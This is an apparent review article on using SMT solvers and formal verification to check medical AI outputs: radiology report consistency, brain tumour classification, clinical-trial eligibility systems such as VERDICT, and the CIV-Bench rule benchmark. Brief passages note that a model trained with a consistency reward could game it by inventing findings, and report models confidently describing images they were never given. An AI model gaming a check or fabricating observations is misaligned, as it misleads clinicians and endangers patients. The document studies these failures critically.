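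By the preprint's definition, soundness after filtering should be 1, because only diagnoses that follow from the Findings remain. The measured value stays below 1, and the revised version doesn't explain why. Most likely, this experiment compares the diagnoses with the dataset's labels instead of the model's Findings, since the published values fit the formulas above under that assumption. The remaining errors would then be diagnoses that follow from the Findings but that, according to the labels, the patient doesn't have.

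The claim holds in a narrow sense. If the solver and the surrounding code work correctly, the translated Findings support every diagnosis in the filtered Impression. Those diagnoses can still be false, and "hallucination" usually covers false diagnoses too.

The filter can also delete a correct diagnosis, such as an effusion, if the model recognised it but didn't describe its signs. Singh and others consider this loss of recall clinically advantageous because fewer false positives mean fewer unnecessary procedures and scans. They didn't measure those outcomes, and the trade-off surely varies by condition. Deleting a correct diagnosis of a collapsed lung could do far more harm than an extra scan. Flagging the diagnosis for a radiologist instead would avoid that risk but take some of the radiologist's time.

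Deleting unsupported diagnoses doesn't add the ones a report missed. Applied to Qwen3-VL-8B's output, the filter would remove about 6 unsupported diagnoses per 1,000 pairs and leave about 130 missed ones. The group suggests prompting such models to state their conclusions more fully, but this would help only if the Findings are correct.

*RadHiera* (2025) uses a similar check during training, without a solver. Software extracts the positive diagnostic labels from each part of a report, and the model gets a reward of 1 if every label in the Impression also occurs in the Findings, and 0 otherwise. Because the check only compares labels, it can't connect a blunted angle to an effusion unless the labelling software does. An empty Impression also gets the full reward, although other parts of the training may discourage it. The model could also get the reward by inventing a finding to match its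 diagnosis. A filter applied after the report is written doesn't encourage this.

### Consistent reports with wrong findings

The verifier checks only the report's text, not the X-ray, so a report can pass even when its findings are wrong. Suppose an X-ray shows healthy lungs, but the model reports a blunted angle and an effusion. The verifier marks the effusion as supported. If the model instead overlooks a real effusion and describes sharp angles, the verifier marks the diagnosis as correctly excluded.

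Wrong findings are common enough to matter. In *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026) asked eight open systems 2,548 yes-or-no questions about chest X-rays. They swapped each image for one from another patient for whom the correct answer was the opposite. A system that relied on the image should have changed its correct answers. Qwen3-VL-32B changed 48% of its correct answers and MedGemma-1.5-4B changed 54%, while LLaVA-Med-7B answered yes to every question and so changed none. On a balanced set of 200 cases, two radiologists scored 86% and 82%, and the systems scored between 50% and 73%.

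These were short questions rather than full reports, and the models are related to those in the Case Western Reserve study but are not all the same versions. Full statements have similar problems, though. In *Automated grounding verification of AI statements about chest radiographs*, Tayebi Arasteh, Joodaki and colleagues (2026) compared AI-written statements with radiologists' reports on the same images. The reports contradicted 102 of 370 statements from MedGemma-1.5-4B, 240 of 4,356 from Qwen3-VL-32B and 2,111 of 2,156 from LLaVA-Med.

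A model may produce a coherent report without an image. In *Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026), the researchers asked leading models from 2025, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, about images they had not supplied. On average, the models confidently described visual details more than 60% of the time. When the team repeatedly asked Gemini 3 Pro for diagnoses from missing medical images, it gave diseases more often than normal results. If an upload fails, a model could therefore produce Findings and an Impression that agree with each other but aren't based on the patient's image. Newer models may do this less, but a consistency check can't detect it.

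Singh and colleagues propose that radiologists verify the findings while the solver verifies the reasoning. Because the closed-world assumption treats unstated findings as absent, the radiologist must read the whole image to look for missing findings as well as check the stated ones. The solver would then have a useful but more limited role, catching errors in reasoning from the Findings to the Impression.

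Other checks use evidence from outside the report. Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues trained verifiers to compare a statement with a radiologist's report and a cited reference text. The training data included pairs of examples with the same statement and citation, where one patient's report agreed with the statement and another's did not. At a threshold that accepted 90% of supported test examples, these verifiers accepted 24% of the AI-written statements that a report contradicted, compared with 83% for verifiers trained without contradicted examples. The method needs an existing report, so it suits a system that answers questions about an image a radiologist has already read, but not one that writes the first draft of the report.

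Rad-Linter, the system in *Multimodal Error Detection in Chest X-ray Reports* (2026), uses a language model to compare a report's wording with the scores an image model gives to each finding. In the main test, it correctly judged whether the wording and score were consistent in 98.5% of pairs, compared with 80.5% for a set of fixed rules. The rules were least accurate, at 64.7%, when the score was high but the report's wording was uncertain. Any method that must turn "possible small effusion" into true or false may have the same problem. Software generated the test's labels, so these percentages don't measure how many clinically confirmed errors Rad-Linter finds. The image model's scores can also be wrong.

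### Decision traces for brain tumours

A solver can also compare a prediction with measurements from the image itself. Çifçi, Karataş and colleagues (2026), in *A Verifiable Framework for Brain Tumor Classification*, trained a network with 28 million parameters to classify single MRI slices as glioma, meningioma, pituitary tumour or no tumour. For each prediction, they store a "formal decision trace" that includes the predicted class, the network's confidence and a few measured features. Separate image-processing code computes the features, so they don't depend on what the network has learned.

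Z3 then checks the record against rules about the predicted class:

- For a glioma, the brightness within the segmented region must vary by more than a threshold of 0.1.
- For a pituitary tumour, the slice's centre of brightness must lie near the middle.
- For a meningioma, there must be many edges near the border of the slice.

Another set of rules requires the class to fit the brightness pattern. In this system, "sat" means the record satisfies every rule, and "unsat" means it breaks at least one.

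The solver doesn't verify the network, although the paper calls this formal verification. The network's 28 million weights never enter the formula, so a "sat" result doesn't show how the network would classify another slice, or even the same slice with one pixel changed. The rules don't need a solver, because the record supplies every number. The team's second checker, written in Python, evaluates the rules directly and agreed with Z3 on every slice.

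The team applied the rules to its own hospital's test set and to BRISC-2025, an external dataset of 6,000 slices:

| | Hospital test set | BRISC-2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions that were wrong | 2.58% | 5.18% |
| Predictions that broke a rule | 1.24% | 2.88% |
| Predictions that were wrong and broke a rule | 0.13% | 0.54% |
| Share of wrong predictions that the rules flagged | 5% | 10% |

About 95% of the network's errors on the hospital's slices passed the check, as did about 90% on the external ones. Most flags were false alarms. One correctly identified glioma was flagged because its brightness variance was 0.098, just below the threshold. On the hospital's slices, about 1 in 10 flagged predictions was wrong, compared with 1 in 40 of the rest, so the flags are somewhat informative. However, the first rate is based on only about two misclassified slices.

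The rules are weak partly because the measurements are only loosely related to the medical facts they represent. The pituitary rule uses the centre of brightness of the whole slice, which probably lies near the middle of most head scans wherever the tumour is. It also assumes horizontal slices, while BRISC-2025 includes views from the front and the side. The meningioma rule treats edges near the border as a sign that the tumour touches the brain's outer lining, but the team left the skull in the images, and the skull also has edges. None of the three class-specific rules applies to a prediction of "no tumour", so they can't catch a missed tumour.

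Çifçi and colleagues describe the rule layer as a prototype and attribute most of the flags to sensitive thresholds. They caution that neither dataset identifies patients, so neighbouring slices from one scan may appear in both the training and test data. When they approximated a stricter split by grouping similar slices, accuracy fell by about 2 percentage points. The error rate may therefore be higher in practice than the low rate on the hospital's slices, which would leave more errors for the rules to catch.

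## Deciding eligibility for clinical trials

Clinical trials admit only patients who meet every inclusion criterion, such as a diagnosis or an age range, and no exclusion criterion, such as pregnancy. Registries publish these criteria as ordinary text, but many resemble logical formulas because they combine thresholds and diagnoses with "and", "or" and "unless". Patient records are harder to handle because they rarely address every criterion. The radiology verifier's closed-world assumption, which treats anything unmentioned as absent, doesn't help when a blood test is missing, because the result could have been normal or abnormal.

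### Searching thousands of trials

*SATIR* (Zhou, Jin and colleagues, 2026) finds candidate trials for a patient. Language models translate the patient's record and each trial's criteria into SMT formulas, typically about 360 lines per trial. Running a solver on every patient-trial pair would take too long, so SATIR converts the formulas into database queries and drops the conditions that a query can't express. Dropping conditions can only let more trials through, so the search finds every trial that the full formulas would match, plus some that they would reject. The search takes 146 milliseconds per patient on a set of 3,621 trials.

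SATIR assumes that a record mentions every salient fact about the patient. For each condition, a language model judges whether a doctor would have written it down, and therefore whether its absence from the record is evidence for it, against it or neither. A record that mentions only "appendicitis" can match a trial for acute appendicitis, because doctors often leave out "acute", but not one for ruptured suppurative appendicitis, which a doctor would have recorded. According to the project's web page, *Handling Missingness with Salience*, the system stores these judgements so that experts can review and override them.

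Among trials that treat a patient's main complaint, SATIR found an average of 3.25 suitable trials per patient, compared with 2.17 for TrialGPT, which uses only language models. GPT-5 judged which trials were suitable. On the benchmark's original labels, which cover only some of the patient-trial pairs, SATIR had lower recall than TrialGPT (0.42 against 0.49). Zhou and colleagues also examined suitable trials that SATIR had missed and found that, of 57 clear failures, 27 came from translation errors and 14 from missing or unspecific evidence.

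### Observed, imputed and unresolved values

In SATIR, a language model reads the original text and makes the final decision on each candidate. *Accountable AI with Grounded, Faithful, Consistent, Actionable Rationales* (2026), by researchers at Stanford, UCLA, Emory University and the Mayo Clinic, presents VERDICT, a system in which a solver makes this decision.

VERDICT builds on SATIR's method to turn a trial's criteria into a formula φ. A language model then searches the patient's notes for the facts that φ mentions, and each condition gets one of three statuses:

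- **Observed:** the notes determine the value.
- **Imputed:** the notes are silent, but a policy supplies a default, such as "assume no drug allergy unless the notes mention one".
- **Unresolved:** neither the notes nor a policy supplies a value.

The policies can reflect common practice or a hospital's own choices. Some depend only on the type of condition, such as a laboratory value. Others depend on the context of the trial, and a language model has to apply these.

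The observed and imputed values together form a second formula, S. Z3 checks φ ∧ S and classifies the patient as eligible if the result is "sat" and ineligible if it is "unsat".

### An invented patient

Suppose a trial requires stage IV cancer and a creatinine level of at most 1.5 mg/dL. Creatinine is a waste product that builds up in the blood when the kidneys weaken. The patient has stage III cancer, the notes contain no creatinine result, and no policy supplies one. The stage is observed and the creatinine is unresolved, so the two formulas are:

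φ: stage = 4 ∧ creatinine ≤ 1.5  
S: stage = 3

No values satisfy both, so the patient is ineligible.

To find what would reverse this decision, VERDICT uses MaxSMT, an extension of SMT with hard and soft constraints. The solver must satisfy every hard constraint and then satisfies as much of the soft ones as it can, measured by their total weight. Bjørner and Phan (2014), in *νZ*, describe the commands for this in Z3, where a soft constraint has a weight of 1 unless the user sets another. VERDICT makes the trial's criteria hard and the patient's values soft:

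```
(declare-const stage Int)
(declare-const creatinine Real)
(assert (>= creatinine 0.0))
(assert (= stage 4))
(assert (<= creatinine 1.5))
(assert-soft (= stage 3))
(check-sat)
(get-model)
```

The solver drops the soft constraint and returns stage IV with a creatinine value of at most 1.5, such as 1.0. The stage is therefore the pivotal condition, the smallest change that would reverse the decision. The new stage matters too, since a change to stage II would not make the patient eligible. The creatinine value is an assumption, which VERDICT reports as "at most 1.5" because the solver could equally have picked 0.8 or 1.2.

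The reversal depends on that assumption, which a clinician might not see. According to the paper's appendix, the written explanation covers assumptions for eligible patients and pivotal conditions for ineligible ones.

Now suppose the cancer progresses to stage IV, so S becomes "stage = 4". The solver can satisfy φ ∧ S by choosing a creatinine of 1.0, and the patient is eligible on the assumption that creatinine is at most 1.5. To find the pivotal condition, VERDICT makes the opposite of φ hard:

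stage ≠ 4 ∨ creatinine > 1.5

The soft constraints are now "stage = 4" and "creatinine = 1.0". Dropping either one is enough, and both have a weight of 1, so they tie. Z3 may report either one, depending on how its search runs.

Creatinine would be the more useful answer, because somebody can measure it. VERDICT could produce this answer by giving recorded facts a weight of 2 and assumptions a weight of 1. Equal weights also make a new blood result count the same as a different stage of cancer, regardless of how realistic each change is.

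### Eligible until something rules it out

When a value is unresolved, the solver picks one that makes the patient eligible, if such a value exists. An "eligible" result from VERDICT therefore means only that nothing known rules the patient out. The metformin check handled a missing eGFR in the opposite way, approving an order only if no value could make it unsafe.

One case from the benchmark shows how little evidence VERDICT can require to find a patient eligible. A 65-year-old man has sudden chest pain and shortness of breath after a hip replacement, and the trial enrols patients with a confirmed pulmonary embolism (a clot in the lung). VERDICT found him eligible although his notes confirmed only one inclusion criterion, the minimum age of 18. It listed 12 items to confirm at a visit, including the clot. ZSPM, a language-model system, found him ineligible because the notes contained no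 scan. The reference label is "eligible", but both answers are reasonable, since VERDICT's suits deciding whom to invite for screening and ZSPM's suits deciding whom to enrol.

A second query could separate patients who qualify whatever their missing values are from those who qualify only if those values are favourable. It would check S together with the negation of φ, and "unsat" would mean that no missing value could exclude the patient.

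VERDICT's list of assumptions gives only a rough idea of this difference, because it can include values that don't affect the decision. If a trial accepts patients with either stage IV cancer or a certain mutation, the mutation is irrelevant for a patient who has stage IV cancer. Z3 still assigns the mutation a value, and VERDICT lists that value with the assumptions that the decision depends on.

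### Accuracy on two benchmarks

The VERDICT team tested the system on 552 patient-trial pairs based on the SIGIR 2016 benchmark and 363 pairs from TREC 2021, all with invented patients. They compared it with several systems that use only language models and one other that uses a solver, called DLSC here. DLSC, which Xu, Beckmann and colleagues (2025) present in *Adaptive LLM-Symbolic Reasoning via Dynamic Logical Solver Composition*, is designed for general reasoning problems. It breaks a problem into parts, selects a solver for them and has a language model write the solver's input.

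The table gives F1 scores, which combine precision and recall for "eligible" verdicts into one number between 0 and 1:

| Benchmark | Language model | VERDICT | Best language-only system | DLSC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIGIR | GPT-4.1 | 0.900 | 0.884 | not tested |
| SIGIR | GPT-4o | 0.836 | 0.806 | not tested |
| SIGIR | GPT-4o mini | 0.754 | 0.691 | not tested |
| TREC | GPT-5 mini | 0.828 | 0.776 | 0.700 |
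| TREC | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.800 | 0.704 | 0.700 |
| TREC | Qwen2.5-7B | 0.738 | 0.663 | 0.470 |

VERDICT ranks first in every row. With GPT-4.1, its lead is too small to be conclusive, and the confidence intervals overlap. DLSC does worse than the best language-only system in every row where it appears, so adding a solver isn't enough by itself to beat language-only systems. The VERDICT team attributes the difference to explicit handling of evidence and missing values.

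F1 favors systems that lean towards "eligible". On the TREC pairs, 190 of which are eligible, a program that approved everyone would have an F1 of 0.687, close to DLSC's best result and above the best language-only score with Qwen. Accuracy doesn't have this bias, and VERDICT still leads DLSC on it, by 83.8% to 73% with GPT-5 mini.

Two details of the TREC test may have helped VERDICT. The team drew 1,000 pairs at random but used only the 363 whose trials already had a compiled formula. If translation had failed for some of the other trials, the test left out VERDICT's hardest cases. GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 also ran at their minimal reasoning setting, which probably hurts a system that reasons in language more than one that leaves the reasoning to Z3.

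The SIGIR labels are weaker evidence than the TREC ones, which come from official human judgements. GPT-5 labelled each SIGIR pair by a vote across five differently worded prompts, which included the competing systems' anonymised explanations. A clinician then checked 32 pairs, chosen to include many on which the systems disagreed, and at first disagreed with GPT-5's label on 15. After reading GPT-5's reasoning, the clinician changed four of those 15 verdicts, kept one and called ten ambiguous.

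Fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on the translation task raised VERDICT's F1 on the TREC pairs from 0.738 to 0.829, about the same as with GPT-5 mini. This could matter for hospitals that can't send records to an outside company.

### Why 59 decisions differed from the labels

With GPT-5 mini, VERDICT disagreed with the TREC labels on 59 of the 363 pairs. The team traced each one by hand:

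| Source of the disagreement | Pairs |
|---|---|
| Missing evidence, resolved differently from the benchmark | 31 |
| Benchmark label reflects relevance, not strict eligibility | 14 |
| Error in translating the text | 10 |
| Criterion that no patient record could settle | 3 |
| Trial text without its inclusion criteria | 1 |

None of the 59 came from faulty deduction, as expected, because the deduction is easy for a solver. Z3 needed only a few milliseconds per pair on the SIGIR set, and its answers are correct given the formulas. The main limitation is that the notes are too short to address many of the criteria. A typical TREC patient description has 136 words, while a trial has a median of nine criteria and as many as 65. Neither benchmark specifies how to treat a criterion that the notes don't address. The labels therefore reflect an unstated policy, and in 31 cases VERDICT's policy led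 to a different answer. More accurate translation or a better solver would not settle which answer was right.

The count of ten translation errors is probably too low, because it includes only errors that made the decision differ from the label. In a separate audit of 40 trials, a language-model judge found that 1,088 of 1,092 individual conditions kept their meaning, but only 328 of 348 complete criteria (94.3%) were fully correct. At that rate, if errors were independent, about four in ten trials with nine criteria would contain at least one error. Most would not change a given patient's result, because they would affect criteria that don't decide the case.

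The audit counted incomplete ranges separately. In at least four of the 40 trials, the formula left out one end of a range, for example by turning "aged 18 to 65" into "at least 18". This error makes a trial easier to enter, so it adds to VERDICT's tendency to judge patients eligible.

### Choosing a policy and following it

The policy for missing values determines which patients reach a doctor. A strict policy might treat any unreported laboratory value as failing. The stage IV patient in the invented example would then be ineligible, with creatinine as the pivotal condition, even though nothing about the patient had changed.

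*Accountable AI with Grounded, Faithful, Consistent, Actionable Rationales* points out that the two kinds of mistake have different consequences. If VERDICT wrongly finds a patient eligible, staff at the trial site will probably notice during screening. If it wrongly finds a patient ineligible, the patient may lose a last treatment option and nobody will find out. The team therefore recommends leaving undocumented criteria unresolved when wrongly excluding a patient would be the worse mistake. Strict policies also disadvantage people with sparse records, who are more likely to have interrupted care or poor insurance. The team did not measure these disparities because the invented patients have no reliable demographic data.

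Once a hospital has chosen a policy, it will want the software to apply it the same way every time. The team gave two language-only systems increasing amounts of help and measured how often they reached the decision that the policy required. LLMMatch is the team's own optimised prompt. With GPT-5, the results were:

| Help given | LLMMatch | ZSPM |
|---|---|---|
| Notes and criteria only | 70.2% | 62.8% |
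| Policy added to the prompt | 67.9% | 66.3% |
| Verified conditions and values also added | 69.9% | 69.4% |
| Policy already applied to each condition | 71.4% | 81.1% |

GPT-5 mini gave similar figures, so the range for the last row is 71% to 81%. At this step the model has a list of conditions with their values and only has to combine them, but it still reaches a different decision in at least 19% of cases. Adding the policy to the prompt made LLMMatch slightly worse. VERDICT always follows the policy at this step if its inputs are correct.

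This is the paper's best evidence for moving the last step, combining the values into a decision, out of the language model. It is weaker evidence for using an SMT solver in particular, since ordinary code could combine the values just as reliably when none is missing. The solver is more useful for finding the smallest change that would reverse the decision.

### Testing whether the decision reverses

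The team calls a system self-faithful if its decision changes when the conditions it names as pivotal change. Testing this requires no labels. For each patient a system rejects, GPT-5 edits the notes to remove the stated reasons. GPT-5, given a second prompt, then discards edits that are incoherent or introduce new problems. The same system then judges the remaining edited notes.

The best language-only result was 65.0%, from a prompt that made GPT-4.1 work through the criteria one by one. LLMMatch reversed its decision in 48.9% of cases and ZSPM in 26.6%. Some of these failures may come from incomplete explanations, since a patient who fails three criteria stays ineligible if the system names only one. However, asking LLMMatch to list every change needed for eligibility raised its rate only to 57.7%.

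VERDICT's reversal rate is 100% by construction, but only for its formulas. When the team tested it on edited notes, as it did the other systems, VERDICT reversed 327 of 388 decisions (84.3%). This result is in the appendix, and the main results table omits VERDICT. A clinician accepted 7 of the 15 edited records sampled for VERDICT, compared with 86 of 103 for the other systems. After adjusting for edit quality, the team estimates VERDICT's rate at 80.9% (confidence interval 56% to 95%). The best language-only system's adjusted rate, 72.7%, is within that interval.

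The guarantee about formulas is easy to prove for ineligible patients. The MaxSMT solution satisfies every criterion, so a patient with those values must be eligible.

For eligible patients, the published algorithm can report a finding as pivotal even when changing it would not make the patient ineligible. Suppose a trial requires a normal ECG or a normal heart scan, and the notes mention neither. The solver might assume a normal ECG and an abnormal scan, and report the ECG as pivotal. An abnormal ECG would then make the patient ineligible only if the other assumptions stayed fixed. When VERDICT runs again with the abnormal ECG, the scan is still unresolved, so the solver can assume it is normal and the patient remains eligible. The team's experiments covered only patients who were ineligible at first, so they could not have revealed this problem.

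The guarantee also doesn't cover whether the language model extracts the right facts from the notes. Suppose the invented patient's notes begin with "stage III" and later describe liver metastases, which would usually mean stage IV. If the model extracts only "stage III", Z3 correctly derives that a stage III patient is ineligible and that the stage is pivotal, but the patient may already qualify.

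A clinician could catch this mistake by comparing the explanation with the notes, and VERDICT's explanations seem easier to use than the alternatives. In blinded comparisons, a clinician preferred them to ZSPM's in 13 of 16 cases, with three ties, and to LLMMatch's in 11 of 16, with two ties. This evidence is limited because one clinician judged only 16 pairs per comparison and the reviewers were coauthors of the paper. The patients' notes were also short and consistent, unlike most hospital records. The team warns that a formal derivation may make reviewers less inclined to check the extracted facts, which the solver takes as given.

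## Proving properties of clinical rules, from guideline models to CIV-Bench

VERDICT applies a solver to one patient at a time. Formal methods can also test the rules themselves before they are applied to any patient, as in the metformin example. Researchers were testing medical guidelines this way long before language models.

### Guidelines before language models

In the early 2000s, the European project Protocure rewrote two published medical protocols in a formal language, one from the American Academy of Pediatrics on jaundice in healthy newborns and one from the Dutch association of general practitioners on type 2 diabetes. *Improving medical protocols by formal methods* (ten Teije, Marcos and colleagues, 2006) reports that the rewriting exposed 17 anomalies in the jaundice protocol and 44 in the diabetes protocol. Most were gaps, such as a warning about a "rapid" rise in bilirubin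 (the pigment that causes jaundice) with no definition of "rapid". Six were contradictions. For example, the jaundice protocol applies only to healthy newborns, and its definition of healthy excludes infants with jaundice in their first 24 hours, but it also includes instructions for these infants.

The team found all 61 anomalies while writing the formal version, before they had proved anything. They then used KIV, an interactive theorem prover, to check whether the jaundice protocol met another organisation's quality standard, which allows at most one bilirubin test after light therapy ends. They found a counterexample in which an infant who stays under observation for more than 24 hours after therapy can have two tests. The protocol does meet the standard under three extra assumptions, which medical experts judged true of most newborns. Three experts also reviewed a selection of the anomalies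 and considered most of those in the jaundice protocol minor, but about half of those in the diabetes protocol very serious. The whole exercise took more than a person-year.

A patient with several diseases follows several guidelines at once, and a drug from one may be harmful alongside a drug from another. Bowles, Caminati and colleagues (2019), in *A framework for automated conflict detection and resolution in medical guidelines*, applied Z3 to British guidelines for type 2 diabetes and hypertension. They modelled each guideline as a graph of treatment steps and took harmful drug combinations from a database. They gave each drug points for effectiveness, subtracted points for each harmful pair, and used Z3 to find the route through both guidelines with the highest total. One conflict was between hydrochlorothiazide, which lowers blood pressure, and the sulfonylureas, which lower blood sugar.

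The points in this example were arbitrary, and a harmful pair counted only if the two steps were fewer than nine time units apart. Z3 found a plan with no penalty for these two drugs. However, patients often take both for years, so a gap between the prescriptions wouldn't necessarily prevent the interaction. In *Balancing Prescriptions with Constraint Solvers*, Bowles and Caminati add side effects to the score and return the three best plans for a clinician to choose from. Their example uses three invented diseases. *Model Checking Clinical Decision Support Systems Using SMT* (2019) proposes a simpler use of solvers, checking whether the logical statements inside decision-support software can all be true together.

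### The items in CIV-Bench

Published guidelines come without a list of their faults, so nobody can say what share of them a method has found. CIV-Bench, the benchmark that the Waymark team released with *Which Decisions Live in the Provable Layer?*, avoids this problem by using synthetic rules with known faults. Most of its 832 items, 612 of which contain a violation, cover eight areas of care:

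| Area | Property |
|---|---|
| Triage | Marking a critical fact as unknown never lowers the patient's urgency |
| Medication | The rules never recommend two drugs that are contraindicated together |
| Tests | A patient with a warning presentation always gets the mandatory tests |
| Diagnosis | The list of possible diagnoses always includes the ones that are dangerous to miss |
| Self-harm | A sign of self-harm always escalates, ahead of any routine task |
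| Social needs | A documented need, such as housing, stays open until an event resolves it |
| Preferences | A patient's stated treatment preference carries over to later visits |
| Opioid use disorder | Maintenance therapy stays on the list of obligations across visits |

Another group of items, the stress tier, is deliberately harder and less realistic. Some contain one dangerous override among many irrelevant rules, and others require checking whether any combination of measurements within the permitted ranges leads to a contraindicated recommendation.

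Some items are sets of decision rules for a single visit, with priorities that settle conflicts between the rules. In one, a safety rule blocks an anti-inflammatory drug for patients who take an anticoagulant, because the combination can cause bleeding, but a higher-priority rule re-enables the drug. The verifier converts the rules into a chain of "if … then … else" conditions, with the highest priority first, so the formula reproduces the fault. Z3 then looks for a patient on an anticoagulant who gets the drug.

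The other items are state machines that follow a patient from visit to visit. The team established the right answers without a solver, by enumerating every input to the decision rules and exploring every reachable state of the machines. It also confirmed each violation by running the rules on a concrete example.

### Missing data and urgency

The triage property compares two patients who differ only in what their records contain. One assignment of values can't express this comparison, so the verifier puts two copies of the rules into the formula, one for each patient.

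Here is an invented example. A triage program assigns urgency from 1 (routine) to 3 (emergency) using chest pain and an ECG, a recording of the heart's electrical activity. The code writes 0 for an unknown ECG, 1 for a normal one and 2 for an abnormal one:

```
(define-fun urgency ((pain Bool) (ecg Int)) Int
  (ite (and pain (= ecg 2)) 3
  (ite (and pain (= ecg 1)) 2
  1)))
(declare-const pain Bool)
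(declare-const ecg Int)
(assert (or (= ecg 1) (= ecg 2)))
(assert (< (urgency pain 0) (urgency pain ecg)))
(check-sat)
```

The keyword "ite" means "if … then … else". The last assertion compares the same patient with an unknown ECG and with a known one, and requires the unknown result to get the lower urgency. Z3 finds such a case. A patient with chest pain and a normal ECG has urgency 2, but without the ECG no earlier rule matches, so the last line assigns urgency 1.

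Giving an unknown ECG the same urgency as a normal one would not fix this. An abnormal ECG gives urgency 3, and marking that result as unknown would lower the urgency to 2, so the formula would still be satisfiable. It becomes unsatisfiable only if every patient with chest pain and no ECG gets urgency 3. The property therefore requires the rules to give a missing result the same urgency as the worst possible result.

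That is sensible for chest pain, but applying the same property to every blood test would send many healthy people to the emergency department. The Waymark team calls its properties illustrative and notes that real triage rules often depend on further conditions.

### Obligations that last several visits

In the state machines, a fault may need a particular sequence of visits. The persistence of a social need can be written in temporal logic, which adds symbols for time:

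□((open ∧ ¬resolved) → ○open)

The symbol □ means "at every visit" and ○ means "at the next visit", so the property requires that a need that is open and unresolved at one visit is still open at the next. A violation always involves two consecutive visits.

In one of the team's case studies, a patient's social need is recorded at an early visit, and several visits later a faulty maintenance step closes it without anyone having addressed it. Random testing reported the faulty rules as safe, but the verifier found the sequence of events by bounded model checking. After the team corrected the rules, the verifier proved by k-induction that no sequence of any length closes the need wrongly.

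Software can also enforce such properties while it runs. *Output Discipline Sets the Floor* (2026) models a medical consultation as a state machine with nine states and two temporal rules. Under the first rule, the software keeps the consultation in its information-gathering state until the symptom data reach a completeness score of 0.6, unless an override applies. The second requires every prescription to lead eventually to a review or an aborted consultation. A monitor can't declare this rule broken while the consultation continues, because the review may still come, but it can check the log afterwards. A proof in advance would show whether the state machine can ever skip the review, but it would have to take the completeness score as given.

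### The febrile infant and the missing neutrophil count

The synthetic items leave open whether real clinical rules fit this format, so the Waymark team also encoded parts of three published guidelines. The most detailed example is the American Academy of Pediatrics' 2021 guideline for infants aged 8 to 60 days who have a fever but look well. In the team's encoding, an infant of 21 days or younger goes into hospital for a full evaluation. An older infant can't go home if any of five findings is present:

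- a temperature above 38.5 °C;
- C-reactive protein, a sign of inflammation in the blood, above 20 mg/L;
- a count of neutrophils, a type of white blood cell, above 4,000 per cubic millimetre;
- procalcitonin, a marker of bacterial infection, of at least 0.5 ng/mL;
- a positive urine test.

The 53 possible ages and five yes-or-no findings give 53 × 2⁵ = 1,696 combinations. Z3 proved that the faithful encoding never allows discharge of an infant who should stay.

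The team then left the neutrophil count out of the discharge rule, as someone might when copying the guideline into software. Write a for age in days and h, c, n, p and u for the five findings in the order above. In simplified form, the faulty rule discharges the infant when

a ≥ 22 ∧ ¬h ∧ ¬c ∧ ¬p ∧ ¬u

and the negated property adds

a ≤ 21 ∨ h ∨ c ∨ n ∨ p ∨ u

The rule excludes every option in the second line except n, so both lines are true only when the neutrophil count is high. Z3 returned the case of a 22-day-old infant with a high count and otherwise normal results. The software would send this infant home. The same fault occurs at every age from 22 to 60 days, so 39 of the 1,696 combinations expose it.

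The proof starts after another part of the software has turned each measurement into yes or no. Many laboratories report neutrophils in thousands, so a count of 4,500 appears as 4.5. If the software compared 4.5 with a threshold of 4,000, it would record the high count as normal, and the verified rule would discharge the infant.

The discharge rule and the safety property also list almost the same findings. The check is useful because it compares the two lists exactly, but someone who misread the guideline and left neutrophils out of both would get a proof that the faulty rule is safe.

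The team tested similar errors in the other two guidelines. Pregnant patients need urgent treatment if their blood pressure stays at or above 160 for the upper reading or 110 for the lower. When the team replaced "or" with "and", Z3 found a case where a patient with only one severe reading went untreated. For stroke, the team's encoding forbids the clot-dissolving drug alteplase if blood pressure is at or above 185/110 or there is bleeding in the skull. When the team left out the lower reading, there was a case where a patient would get the drug despite a forbidden pressure.

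In all three cases the team introduced the error itself, and according to the preprint none of the guidelines was at fault. Protocure found its 61 anomalies in the published texts, mostly because its users had to settle what the text had left open when they put it into a formal language, a step that is already finished when CIV-Bench begins.

### Results on 832 rule sets

Besides GPT-5.5 and random testing, the team compared its verifier with the much smaller model Qwen3-8B as a judge:

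| Method | Violations found, of 612 | False-safe verdicts | False alarms, of 220 | Mean time per item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Z3 verifier | 612 | 0 | 0 | 3 milliseconds |
| GPT-5.5 as judge | 612 | 0 | 0 | 5.9 seconds |
| Qwen3-8B as judge | 602 | 6 | 11 | 30.2 seconds |
| Random testing | 569 | 43 | 0 | 4 milliseconds |

Qwen3-8B gave 17 wrong verdicts, all on the stress tier. It missed ten violations, but the preprint counts only six of these as false-safe and reports no abstentions, which leaves the other four unexplained. On the eight realistic areas, which most resemble clinical work, it found all 528 violations without a false alarm, so a model small enough to run on local hardware was as accurate there as Z3.

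GPT-5.5 would need about 80 minutes for the whole benchmark, and Z3 about 2.5 seconds. That difference rarely matters for rules that change a few times a year, but it would matter more if software edited the rules continually or checked them before every action.

Three physicians, from internal medicine, emergency medicine and hospital medicine, independently reviewed 30 of the more readable items. By majority vote, they found 16 of the 20 violations and raised one false alarm. They found every violation that required three or fewer conditions to coincide, but only one of the four that required six. On the same items, random testing found 18 violations, and Z3 and the language-model judge each found all 20.

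The physicians often disagreed with one another, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.22 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). The subset is small, and tracing priorities through a list of rules is unlike most clinical work, but the result is still a reason for caution at hospitals that rely on a clinician to approve decision rules by reading them.

### Why 1,000 random tests miss a rare sequence

If a random test exposes a fault with probability p, and the tests are independent, the chance that at least one of 1,000 tests exposes it is

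1 − (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰

For the missing neutrophil count, p is 39/1,696, or about 2.3%, if every combination is equally likely. The chance that 1,000 random tests would all fail to find the fault is then less than one in ten billion, so random testing would have been enough for the most realistic example in the preprint.

Sequences are harder because the probabilities multiply. Suppose one of four events can happen at each visit, and only one exact sequence exposes the fault:

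| Visits in the sequence | p | Chance that 1,000 tests find the fault |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 in 64 | over 99.9% |
| 4 | 1 in 256 | 98% |
| 5 | 1 in 1,024 | 62% |
| 6 | 1 in 4,096 | 22% |
| 8 | 1 in 65,536 | 1.5% |

The benchmark shows a similar decline. Random testing found every violation up to depth four (four coinciding conditions or four visits), 56.5% at depth six, all of them at depth eight, and 35.7% at depth twelve. The preprint attributes the exception at depth eight to a different mix of items. Depth is only a rough guide to p, since a fault that many sequences can trigger is easy to find however long they are.

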